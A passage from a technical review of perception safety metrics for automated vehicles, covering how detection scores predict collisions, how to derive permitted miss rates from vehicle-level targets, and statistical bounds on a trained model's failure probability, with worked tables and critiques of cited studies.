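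Most of the critical misses were probably not dangerous. The reachable sets ignore lanes and kerbs, so an oncoming car on the far side of the road can count as a possible collision. About 90% of the critical missed cars were outside the car's path, typically by more than 20 metres. When Kaul and colleagues instead projected a single path for each vehicle and checked whether the two paths met, the number of critical misses, including trucks, fell from 2,946 to 47.

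The true number of dangerous misses could be between those figures or below 47. The wide zone includes objects that would never have come near the car, while the single path leaves out a child on the kerb who is about to run into the road. Kaul and colleagues recommend their metrics for finding recordings that deserve a closer look, not for certifying safety. A zone based on mapped lanes would remove many of the false alarms but would need a separate rule for people who leave the pavement.

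### How much of the planner belongs in the metric?

Hoss and colleagues describe a trade-off between these approaches. The simplest one they reviewed, by Berk and colleagues, assumes that a fixed share of the errors in each area around the vehicle is critical, for instance a larger share directly ahead than to the side. This metric needs no planner, so its results remain usable when the planner changes, but whether an error is dangerous generally depends on the planner. Testers could instead inject errors into a simulation of the whole vehicle, but they would have to repeat the work after every minor planner update.

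As a compromise, RSS and reachable sets replace the planner with a formal rule, and the results hold for any planner that obeys it. According to Hoss and colleagues, Salay and colleagues extended this idea to classification errors with a metric called incurred severity. It compares the worst injury that could result if the planner acts on the perceived scene with the worst that could result if it acts on the true scene. If the planner drives less cautiously around cyclists than around pedestrians, classifying a pedestrian as a cyclist increases incurred severity.

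In the Tempe crash, Uber's software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg, which was dangerous because of how the software used those classifications to predict her path. A planner-centric metric could have revealed this danger, but only if it had used Uber's own planner.

That dependence on the planner has drawbacks. According to *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), planner-centric scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner, and developers need to verify that planner first. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) points out that a planner trained on perfect object lists may react differently from one tuned to a real perception system, and that the size of a PKL value is hard to interpret. A more serious problem would arise if the planner tended to ignore children. Missing a child would then hardly change its plan, so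 the metric would rate the miss as harmless.

The planner-centric approach seems better for a manufacturer with one vehicle and one planner, as long as engineers repeat the evaluation whenever the planner changes. A formal rule is more useful to a supplier that sells the same perception system to several manufacturers.

### Do these metrics predict collisions?

A safety metric should predict collisions better than average precision does, but few researchers have checked this. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested 16 lidar detectors in the same simulated car on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic, and compared each detector's scores with the number of collisions.

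Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report a similar comparison from an earlier study of theirs. Their own metric, NDS-USC, is the mean of NDS and a measure of whether each box covers the real object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. The correlations below are absolute values, where 1 would mean that the metric and the collisions lie on a straight line:

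| Metric | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| Average precision, near objects weighted more | 0.955 | – |
| NDS-USC | – | 0.925 |
| Average distance between the two plans | 0.770 | – |
| Distance between the ends of the two plans | 0.653 | – |

In both studies, a metric that accounts for the car's position did best. Average precision also did well, at least in the first study, probably because a detector that finds more objects overall also finds more of the dangerous ones.

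The planner-centric metrics did worst, even though Schreier and colleagues calculated them with the same planner that drove the car. These metrics averaged the distance in metres between the two plans over all frames. Small, harmless changes may make up most of such an average and obscure the few dangerous ones. The researchers did not test PKL, so these results don't show how well it performs.

These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 16 detectors. The 95% interval is about 0.74 to 0.97 for average precision and 0.87 to 0.98 for the version weighted by distance. Half of the detectors were earlier training stages of the other half, so they provide less independent evidence than 16 unrelated detectors would. Schreier and colleagues used only one planner, and Liao and colleagues were testing a metric they had designed.

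The evidence therefore gives some support for weighting objects by distance, but none yet for replacing average precision with a comparison of plans. All of this evidence comes from simulation. A high correlation is also useful only for ranking detectors, because it does not show how many collisions per hour to expect from a given score.

### When there is no object list

All these metrics need a list of objects to compare with the truth. End-to-end driving models, in which one network learns the whole task from sensor data to planned path, do not have to produce such a list, but many do. *DriveMamba* (2026), for example, evaluates such a model on mAP and NDS as well as on its planned path.

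Liao and colleagues made the plans of another end-to-end model, SparseDrive, safer by training its detection part with more weight on errors on the side of an object facing the car. In the stronger of two versions, a point 8 metres away on a vehicle centred at 10 metres has 2.4 times the weight of the centre. The share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, even though detection got slightly worse by the usual score, NDS, which fell from 52.4% to 51.5%.

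An end-to-end model's object list is weaker evidence of how the vehicle will behave than a conventional system's, because the planning part may work from the network's internal features instead of the final bounding boxes. The vehicle could then brake for a pedestrian who is missing from the list, or ignore one who is on it.

If a model has no object list, testers can still measure its planned path. *DriveMamba* and *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) both measure how far the planned path is from the path a recorded vehicle took, and how often the car would hit another road user if it followed the plan. This is called open-loop testing because the car never drives the plan. Details of the calculation can distort the results. *DriveMamba* points out that earlier evaluations divided the road into half-metre squares, so a car passing close to a small obstacle could count as hitting it.

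Open-loop scores may not reliably predict how well a model drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the distance from the recorded path has no reliable correlation with performance in closed-loop tests, where a simulator carries out the plan and the scene responds. The paper examines NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, using eight models with published results on both NAVSIM and a closed-loop simulation. NAVSIM's overall score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score. The correlation was 0.83 for the component that measures progress along the route, but only 0.45 for the collision component, which could easily be due to chance with eight models. The closed-loop score itself penalises slow driving, so the high overall correlation is not evidence that NAVSIM predicts safety.

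In closed-loop tests, developers can count collisions directly. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* reports the share of 913 simulated scenes in which the car hits something with its front or side. Even a model with no such collisions in the test could still have them in up to about one in 300 similar scenes, at 95% confidence. The count also leaves out collisions where another vehicle hits the car from behind, so it would miss the typical result of braking for an object that isn't there.

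*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) counts how often a simulated car failed to brake when it had to and how often it braked hard without need, over 155 routes driven three times each. These are the effects on the car's behaviour of what Oboril and colleagues define as safety-relevant Type II and Type I errors, respectively. The system tested has a detector, but the counts require only the simulator's true state and the car's braking, so they would work equally well for a model without an object list.

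For such a model, though, the counts cannot separate perception errors from planning errors. If the car does not brake for a child, the network may have failed to register her, or it may have registered her and planned badly. Testers can check whether she influenced the planned path by removing her from the simulated scene. If the path stays the same, she had no influence on it, but either failure could be the reason.

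## How rarely may perception fail if the vehicle is to meet its target?

Many perception errors do no harm, so a target for the whole vehicle, such as one severe collision in a million hours, does not directly limit how often perception may fail. Engineers first need to know how likely an error is to end in a collision. They can then calculate a permitted error rate from the target, or an expected number of collisions from a measured error rate.

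### Multiplying errors by danger

In the model of Oboril and colleagues, a collision requires a perception error to coincide with a traffic situation in which that error is dangerous. Suppose errors occur at random at a rate of λ_p per hour, and each has the same probability p_S of falling in a dangerous situation. The expected number of collisions per hour is then

λ = λ_p · p_S

and the mean time between failures (MTBF) is 1/λ. The full model has one such product for errors that understate the danger and another for errors that overstate it. Both factors can change with speed, so the model also splits driving into speed ranges. If the car spends a share p_i of its time in range i, the collision rate for one type of error is

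λ = Σ p_i · λ_i · p_S,i

Oboril and colleagues applied the formula to missed vehicles on German motorways, using highD, a dataset of 150 hours of drone-recorded traffic. They count a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead is braking, or if the car could reach it within five seconds. They allow for the car speeding up at 2 m/s², so following at the same speed counts as dangerous whenever the gap is under 25 metres.

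| Speed | Share of driving time | Dangerous share of that time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| All | 100% | | 19.9% |

If the miss rate is the same at every speed, about one miss in five falls in a dangerous situation. A target of 10⁶ hours between collisions therefore allows 10⁻⁶ / 0.199, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶, misses per hour. That is one miss in 200,000 hours, or nearly 23 years of continuous driving. Matching human drivers, who have one accident per 1.3 × 10⁵ hours in Oboril and colleagues' baseline, would allow 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ misses per hour. Human drivers have at most one accident with serious or fatal injuries per 4 × 10⁵ hours, so if only those accidents count, the limit is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ or lower. These limits cover only severe misses, which could lead to serious or fatal injuries.

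The assumption about speed is doubtful because a faster car has to detect objects from farther away, which is harder. At a given distance, such as 50 metres, a sensor is no more likely to miss an object when the car drives faster. Oboril and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable as long as the sensors reach beyond the required safety distance.

The 19.9% is uncertain too. The distribution of speeds kept changing with each recording the researchers added, so 150 hours were not enough to determine it. The recordings are also of human drivers, and an automated car that kept larger gaps might spend half as much time in dangerous situations. It could then miss vehicles twice as often and still meet the target.

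### An academic detector in the model

To estimate a collision rate from a measured miss rate, Oboril and colleagues used the severe misses by PointPillars, an academic lidar detector, in the Lyft recordings. Those misses occurred in 17 frames over 5,040 seconds, which is 12.1 per hour. (The paper prints "per second", but its later results fit the hourly figure.) Multiplying this rate by 0.199 gives 2.4 collisions per hour, or one about every 0.4 hours. The detector's miss rate is 2.4 million times the rate permitted for a target of 10⁶ hours.

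This calculation demonstrates the method and is not a forecast for any real car. It combines misses in cities with traffic on motorways, and it uses a single lidar, whereas a commercial car would have several kinds of sensor.

The result also depends on what counts as one miss. The 17 frames belonged to three separate misses, which lasted 3.4 seconds in total. Counting each miss once gives 2.1 misses per hour and 2.3 hours between collisions, nearly six times as long as counting each frame. With only three misses, the 95% interval for the time between collisions runs from 0.8 to 11 hours. Counting misses also has a flaw, since it gives a miss of a fifth of a second the same weight as one of three seconds.

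The permitted rate is almost impossible to test by counting errors per frame. These recordings run at five frames per second, so 5 × 10⁻⁶ missed frames per hour is one missed frame in 3.6 billion.

### When misses and danger coincide

Multiplying two averages is correct only if misses are no more frequent in dangerous situations than in others. Rain can break this condition, as noted earlier, and some invented numbers show how large the effect can be:

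| Weather | Share of time | Misses per hour | Dangerous share | Contribution to collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 0.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rain | 10% | 10⁻⁴ | 0.4 | 4.00 × 10⁻⁶ |

The average miss rate is 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and the average dangerous share is 0.13. Their product is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, or one collision in about 710,000 hours. The true rate is the sum of the last column, 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, or one collision in about 240,000 hours. The product of the averages is too low by a factor of 2.9, and 98% of the collisions happen in the rain. In general,

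average of (λ_p · p_S) = (average λ_p) · (average p_S) + covariance of λ_p and p_S

The covariance is positive when misses and danger tend to rise together.

The model can handle this case because it already adds up the results for different mission profiles, such as motorway and city driving, and a developer could treat rain as another profile. Misses and danger would then need to be independent only within each profile. But both sets of recordings must include rain, and every further split leaves less data for each profile. Oboril and colleagues advise using fewer, broader categories when data are scarce.

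Another dependence is harder to remove by splitting. Perception can miss a vehicle only when there is one, and a miss is severe only if the vehicle is close. These are largely the situations that p_S describes, so the share of severe misses that fall in dangerous situations is probably well above 0.2. Because this share cannot exceed 1, assuming independence in the motorway example can underestimate the collision rate by a factor of about five at most. A cautious developer could drop the assumption and limit severe misses to 10⁻⁶ per hour, the same limit as for collisions.

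### A limit for each distance

Under a single limit on the perception failure rate, a miss at 150 metres counts the same as a miss at 30 metres. Yu and colleagues instead divide the road ahead into eight bands and give each its own limit. Their target for the vehicle is 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the figure based on American accident data.

Simulations using pairs of vehicles from highD, one following the other, measured how often a missed detection would be dangerous. The vehicle in front braked hard, and the car behind followed the RSS rules but failed to detect it for a set time. The share of cases that ended in a collision, which gives the danger for each distance band, was highest between 25 and 50 metres.

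Many combinations of limits would meet the target, so Yu and colleagues chose the one that requires the least testing. Testing a limit takes a time roughly proportional to its inverse. It follows that the best limit for a band is inversely proportional to the square root of its danger. If misses in one band are four times as likely to cause a collision, its limit is half as high. The researchers also required the limits to rise with distance. For misses lasting one second, they obtained:

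| Distance to the vehicle ahead | Permitted misses per hour |
|---|---|
| 0–25 m | 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 25–50 m | 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50–75 m | 2.63 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 75–100 m | 8.23 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100–125 m | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 125–150 m | 4.65 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 150–175 m | 7.48 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 175–200 m | 1.56 × 10⁻³ |

The farthest band can have about 300 times as many misses as the nearest and the vehicle can still meet its target. Showing with 95% confidence that perception meets the limit for the strictest band would still take 590,000 hours of driving without a miss in that band. A hundred cars driving day and night would need about eight months, and the developer would need an independent record of every vehicle present. Directly demonstrating a rate of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour would take 4.4 million hours.

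The limits apply only to a car that drives like the simulated one. Yu and colleagues compared three driving models on 334 recorded cases of another vehicle cutting in on congested Chinese motorways. A model of a competent and careful driver, taken from a United Nations regulation, crashed in three cases. RSS and a third model, which brakes in proportion to the risk, crashed in none. A better planner can tolerate more perception errors, so developers would have to repeat the calculation with their own planner.

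The calculation also allocates the whole budget to missed vehicles. Yu and colleagues leave out ghost detections because they expect few collisions when a car responds to ghosts according to RSS. If ghosts cause collisions, for instance when the car behind follows closely, the limits on misses must be stricter.

### How wrong may a position be?

Errors in position and speed are limited by a fixed maximum size instead of a permitted frequency. For a car driving at 130 km/h behind a vehicle doing 80 km/h, RSS requires a gap of 109.4 metres with Yu and colleagues' parameters. If perception overestimates the gap, the car gets too close and cannot stop in time when the vehicle ahead brakes hard.

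The researchers accept a speed difference of at most 50 km/h at impact, which in their simulation allows a position error of 17 metres. A short calculation gives nearly the same result. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² but starts braking x metres too late to stop in time hits a stationary vehicle at √(2 · 6 · x) metres per second, which is 51 km/h for 17 metres.

The permitted speed error is about 10 km/h. If the vehicle ahead is travelling at around 130 km/h, misjudging its speed by that much changes the required gap by 16 to 17 metres, which already uses up the allowance for position. Both errors can occur together, and in the example with 130 and 80 km/h, a car with both at their limits would be 28 metres short and would hit the other vehicle at 66 km/h.

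The 17-metre limit is reasonable only at long range and for a collision between two vehicles. An error of that size or an impact at 50 km/h would be disastrous for the woman in the dark coat, 25 metres ahead of the car. A fixed maximum also does not specify how often a trained model may exceed it. Some errors will be larger than 17 metres, and the budget includes no share for them.

### Dividing the limit among components

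A team that builds only the camera detector needs a limit for its own part. Yu and colleagues use Shapley values for this, in a method published in a peer-reviewed journal in August 2025. Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide a team's winnings. Each player receives the average amount by which the winnings rise when that player joins, across all possible groups of teammates.

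Here the players are six properties of the detectors, and the winnings are the performance of the tracker that combines them. The researchers fed the tracker with results from a camera detector and a lidar detector on KITTI recordings. They replaced the detectors' errors with the correct answers in small steps and observed how much the tracker improved. A linear model fitted to the results gives the weight of each property. For the tracker's miss rate, the weights and the resulting limits were:

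| Property | Weight | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar: accuracy of the boxes | −0.0476 | at least 97.6% |
| Lidar: misses | 0.0231 | 3.49% |
| Camera: misses | 0.0030 | 9.67% |
| Camera: accuracy of the boxes | −0.0019 | at least 87.8% |
| Camera: false positives | 0.0004 | 74.45% |
| Lidar: false positives | −0.0003 | 68.34% |

Reducing the lidar's misses helps about eight times as much as reducing the camera's by the same amount. A developer can therefore use the weights to decide where to start. False positives barely affect how many vehicles the tracker misses, so their limits are extremely loose. A limit based on unnecessary braking would have to be much stricter.

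The limits rest on a unit error. To derive them, Yu and colleagues require the tracker's miss rate to fall from 0.048, measured on test recordings, to 5.87 × 10⁻⁶, which is the hourly limit for the band from 25 to 50 metres. Even if the units matched, the linear model would be too coarse, because rounding alone could shift the 0.048 by 0.0005, or 85 times the limit.

The same mistake affects the final check. The researchers generated 1,000 variations of detector output that met the component limits and ran the tracker on each. Their 2025 preprint reports a miss rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ per frame and concludes that this meets the requirement. That number is larger than 5.87 × 10⁻⁶, and a limit per frame is far less strict than the same limit per hour. At ten frames per second, the reported rate is about five missed frames per hour. The printed counts suggest a lower rate. The tracker missed one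 frame in 65 of the variations and two frames in 12, for a total of 89 misses in 1,000 runs of 5,793 frames. That is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per frame, which is still about one missed frame every two hours.

The limit applies to misses lasting a full second, and no variation had more than two missed frames. But the 5,793 frames cover less than ten minutes of driving, so the absence of long misses shows, at 95% confidence, only that they occur fewer than 19 times an hour. The 1,000 variations replay the same scenes, so they do not count as separate drives. Even if they did, the bound would be 0.019 per hour, more than 3,000 times the limit. The test shows that better detectors improve the tracker, but not that the tracker meets its target.

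### Proving a system safe and proving it unsafe

The methods described so far need assumptions about how errors depend on each other. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) makes two calculations, one deliberately pessimistic and one optimistic, instead of choosing a single assumption. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, has since adopted the approach in an annex.

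The example is a car that drives at constant speed along a straight road on which stationary objects occasionally appear. It brakes fully as soon as perception places an object within a certain distance. That distance is longer than the car needs to stop, so perception gets several chances, and one good estimate is enough. The car hits the object only if every estimate in this zone is too large. The expected number of collisions is therefore

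expected number of objects · P(every estimate is too large)

For the pessimistic calculation, suppose that the errors coincide completely, so that if the best estimate fails, all the others fail too. The probability of a collision is then no higher than the probability p that this estimate is too large. A value of p low enough for the vehicle to meet its target is therefore sufficient for safety, however the errors depend on one another.

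The optimistic calculation assumes that errors are independent. With n chances, and an error probability of at least p at each, the probability of a collision is at least pⁿ. The car can be safe only if pⁿ is no higher than the target allows. Errors could be distributed even more favourably, with each failure making the next less likely, but Vaicenavicius and colleagues expect the opposite in successive frames.

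Suppose the car may hit at most one object in 1,000 and has five frames in which to detect each. It certainly meets the target if p is at most 0.1%, and it fails if p is above 25%, because 0.25⁵ is about 0.001. Between these values, the result also depends on how misses are correlated across frames. With a detector that fails in 10% of frames, the car would hit one object in 100,000 if the errors were independent, but about one in 15 if each miss were followed by another with probability 0.9, as in the Markov chain described earlier.

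### Smaller samples, with a condition

The same method divides the evidence into two parts. Suppose the target is fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres. The developer shows that the vehicle encounters fewer than one object per 100 kilometres, and that perception misses fewer than one object in 1,000. Multiplying the two bounds gives the target.

The combined result has a lower confidence level than either bound alone. If each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%, so the combined confidence is at least 90%. If the data sets are independent, it is 90.25%.

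Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate how much data a developer would need to show, with 90% confidence, that a car meets a stricter target of one collision per million kilometres. They assume that the true density of objects is 0.0005 per kilometre and the true miss probability is 0.0005, and they want an 80% chance of showing that each is below 0.001. The developer would need to survey 26,498 kilometres of road and test perception on 15,922 samples. A direct test would require 2.3 million kilometres without a collision, and a car with these true values would pass it only 56% of the time.

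However, at 0.0005 objects per kilometre, a car would have to travel about 32 million kilometres to meet 15,922 of them. The saving therefore depends on staging the encounters or taking them from existing recordings. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest that designed laboratory experiments could supply the perception data, but their formula requires the miss probability for an object picked at random from the real road. If the test consists mostly of clean cardboard boxes in daylight, while the road has dark tyre fragments at night, the product can be far too low.

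Developers can reuse both parts. If they change the detector, they repeat only the perception test. If the car moves to another region, they survey the roads there and check whether the objects resemble the old ones.

Betschinske and colleagues divide the rate of unnecessary emergency braking in a similar way. A system that brakes unnecessarily must first predict a collision that will not happen. These false predictions may be much more common than false braking, so testers can measure their rate with less driving. They then multiply that rate by the probability that a false prediction leads to braking, which gives the rate of unnecessary braking. That probability is expensive to measure, and one proposal is to run the current software on recordings from an earlier vehicle. The tester must then show that both vehicles produce the same kinds of false predictions, and Betschinske and colleagues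 list this proof as missing. They also warn that there is no established method for adjusting a probability measured on an older system.

### The linking argument

Vaicenavicius and colleagues call their example greatly simplified, and it omits weather, crowds and other conditions that affect perception. *The missing link*, by researchers at the University of Waterloo and the Japanese supplier DENSO, proposes a general template that includes such conditions. The template connects the claim that the vehicle is safe to test results for single frames, using a formula for every step.

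The top claim limits the probability of a crash caused by perception. The developer divides this limit among dangerous scenarios, such as approaching a stopped car or turning left across oncoming traffic. If S is a scenario and M is a sequence of errors that can cause a crash in it, the contribution is

P(S) · P(M | S) · P(crash | S, M)

The middle term is the important difference from the model of Oboril and colleagues. It is the probability of the errors within the dangerous scenario rather than their average probability over all driving, so the calculation no longer has to assume that misses and danger are independent.

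The developer then splits the middle term by conditions that affect only perception, such as light or crowding, and relates the error sequence in each condition to the miss rate in single frames. Two further claims cover what the developer's lists might leave out. The first sets a limit on crashes that belong to no listed scenario. As possible evidence, *The missing link* cites an American classification that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, though it describes crashes by human drivers. The second is that no crash can happen in the scenario without one of the listed error sequences.

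The worked example uses PointPillars, the same detector as in the motorway model. A car approaches a stopped one at up to 40 km/h, and in the longest approach the detector processes 55 frames. A crash requires at least 14 misses: nine before the tracker drops the stopped car, and five more without braking. The researchers measured the miss rate on KITTI frames with a car ahead and added a margin for sampling error:

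| Scene | Frames tested | Missed | Upper bound on the miss rate | Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded (more than ten objects within 40 m) | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

The chance of a dangerous sequence is about 10⁻⁴ per approach, weighted by how often each type of scene occurs. Crowded scenes account for 89% of that risk, even though the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them than in other scenes, because the margin of error is wide with only 67 crowded frames. A developer should test more crowded frames before trying to improve the detector for crowds.

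The researchers assume a stopped car at every intersection, with one intersection every 500 metres, or 80 an hour at 40 km/h. They treat every such sequence as a crash. The final result is a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. This safety level is less strict than it looks because a frame lasts only a tenth of a second. The result corresponds to one crash in about 125 hours.

The last column of the table is calculated on the assumption that misses are independent from frame to frame. *The missing link* acknowledges that this assumption is reasonable for typical cars but not for unusual ones, which the detector may miss in every frame. If one car in 1,000 were never detected, the measured miss rate of 5.2% would hardly change, but the chance of a dangerous sequence would rise by 10⁻³, which is ten times the calculated total.

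The pessimistic reasoning of Vaicenavicius and colleagues shows how much depends on the assumption that misses are independent. At a miss rate of 6.7%, the detector misses an average of 3.7 of the 55 frames. If its misses always came in groups of exactly 14, a dangerous group would occur in 3.7/14, or 26%, of approaches, compared with about one in 87,000 if the misses were independent. Both cases have the same miss rate per frame, so single frames alone can't show where a real detector lies between them. Developers also need recordings of whole approaches, including approaches to unusual cars.

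## How can the failure probability of the trained model be estimated?

A limit on perception errors is useful only if a developer can check whether the trained model meets it. The simplest way is to run the model on labelled test data and count the failures.

### The bound from a test set

Suppose the model fails on each input with probability p, and the test uses n independent, random inputs of the kind the model will meet in use. The probability of seeing at most k failures is

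P(at most k failures) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. If there are no failures, the sum reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ and the bound is about 3.0/n. This is the same as the zero-failure bound on driving time, but with inputs instead of hours.

| Failures in 10,000 inputs | Observed rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
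|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |

Under SIL 3, a car that meets ten pedestrians an hour may miss at most one in a hundred million. To show that a model stays within this limit, a tester would have to run it on 300 million pedestrians without a miss. The labels would also have to be far more accurate than those in today's datasets.

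### What counts as one sample?

Because misses persist from frame to frame, 10,000 consecutive video frames provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent inputs. In the Markov chain described earlier, misses come in runs of ten on average. A test with no misses limits how often runs begin, so the bound on the miss rate is ten times higher, at 3 × 10⁻³ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁴. In the worst case, the detector finds each person either in every frame or in none. If the 10,000 frames show 50 people, the effective sample size is then 50 and the bound is 5.8%.

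Dong and colleagues therefore count only the frame in which an object first appears, for instance when it first covers a certain number of pixels. Each object then supplies one sample.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) make a similar choice for a safety monitor, a classifier that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. They count decisions rather than camera frames, and concede that even decisions are only approximately independent. Their invented log of 50,000 decisions contains two unnecessary interventions and two missed ones. At 95% confidence, the binomial upper bound on the probability of failure per decision is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ for missed interventions and 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ for either kind of failure.

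Salako and Muhammad find that, in conservative Bayesian inference, cautious use of logs that do not record the kind of failure can still lead to dangerously optimistic claims. With such a log, a tester might count all four failures as missed interventions to be on the safe side. The right answer is also harder to establish here than for an image, because once the monitor has made the car brake, nobody can observe whether the braking was necessary. Testers have to simulate what would have happened without it.

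### Why test images are rarely representative

The binomial bound also requires a random sample, and most image datasets are not random. In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) describe the usual procedure as quota sampling. The creators choose the classes, and often the number of images in each, then fill the quotas with whatever they can photograph or find online. A driving dataset may have the right share of night scenes but too few people in dark coats, because its creators set no quota for clothing.

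Classifiers trained on two well-known datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, did much worse on new test sets that researchers assembled by the original procedure. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that larger datasets will not help and that test sets have little statistical foundation. They would rather examine how a model reaches its decisions.

That conclusion seems too strong for driving. Goldman and Tsotsos allow an exception where some process generates the images, as with all the X-rays that one hospital takes in a year. A fleet of cars that records at random moments comes close to this, although its sample represents only its own routes and seasons. They also ask whether a billion images would be enough if 10²⁰ are possible. For a random sample, the number of possible images hardly matters, because the bound depends on the number of images in the sample.

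### Estimating the operational profile

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in use. For an automated vehicle, it must give the probabilities of situations within the operational design domain, not just list the possible scenarios, as *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out.

A developer can estimate a coarse profile from a log. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which deals with language models, divides the inputs into groups of similar difficulty and counts how often each group occurs. It expresses the uncertainty with the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives a range instead of a single value. If m of M logged inputs belong to a group, its share lies between

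m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

where s, often 1 or 2, sets how cautious the range is. Suppose a log of 1,000 pedestrians contains 20 at dusk and none in snow. With s = 2, the share at dusk is 2.0% to 2.2%, and the share in snow is 0% to 0.2%. If the model missed everyone in snow, this could add up to 0.2 percentage points to the overall miss rate. The range is narrow because it assumes that the log is typical of later use. A summer log says little about December.

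### Testing each condition separately

Once the profile is known, the test sample no longer has to match it. In stratified testing, the tester measures the miss rate in each condition and then weights the rates by the profile. The earlier model misses one pedestrian in 20 at dusk and one in 1,000 by day, in a city where 20% of pedestrians appear at dusk. A random sample of 10,000 pedestrians estimates the model's overall miss rate with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. A stratified sample with 63% of its pedestrians at dusk needs only about 4,400 pedestrians for the same precision.

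The gain depends on finding failures. If a test of 10,000 pedestrians finds no misses, taking 63% of them at dusk raises the upper bound on the overall miss rate from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, because only about 3,700 pedestrians then represent daytime, which makes up 80% of use.

Testers can also form the groups from the model's own behaviour. According to Dong and colleagues, Li and colleagues did this in 2019 so that fewer images need labels. In 2021, Guerriero and colleagues used signs of likely misclassification to select test images. Their method exposes many failures and still gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

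### Dividing the input space into cells

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the inputs much more finely. It treats each input as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, cuts that space into small cells, and estimates the probability of misclassification per input in four steps.

Each cell should contain inputs with only one correct label. The researchers have observed that images with different labels in image datasets are always at least some minimum distance apart, so they estimate this distance from the data and make the cells smaller than it.

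Kernel density estimation is used to estimate how often each cell occurs. It places a small bell curve over every recorded input and adds the curves up. The height of the total at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's volume, gives the estimated share of inputs that fall in that cell during use.

To measure the failures in each cell, the method generates random inputs inside the cell, runs the model on them and counts the outputs that differ from the correct label. A robustness test is similar, but it only checks whether small changes to an input change the output, so a classifier that labels everything "dog" would pass.

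**Adding up the cells.** If wᵢ is the share of cell i and λᵢ the proportion of its inputs that the model misclassifies, the overall probability is

λ = Σ wᵢ · λᵢ

Both factors are estimates, so the result has a variance:

Var(λ) = Σ ( λᵢ² · Var(wᵢ) + wᵢ² · Var(λᵢ) + Var(wᵢ) · Var(λᵢ) )

The upper bound at 97.5% confidence is λ plus 1.96 times the square root of this variance.

An invented case with three cells shows the arithmetic. The tester runs 1,000 random inputs in each cell, and the ± figures are standard errors:

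| Cell | Share of use | Misclassified, of 1,000 | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% ± 1% | 1 | 0.09% |
| B | 9% ± 1% | 20 | 0.18% |
| C | 1% ± 0.3% | 200 | 0.20% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.47% |

The standard error of the total is 0.12 percentage points, so the upper bound is 0.70%. The rarest cell contributes the most. If cell C really made up 3% of use and cell A 88%, the probability would be 0.87%, which is above the bound. The reliability of the bound therefore depends on the error margins that the tester assigned to the profile.

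### What the experiments found

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three sets of points in a square, which stand in for a simple classification task, and on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

| Data | Error on the test set | Average over cells, equal weights | Weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
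| Points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the main example, the weighted figure is higher than the plain average because the model fails mostly near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs are most common.

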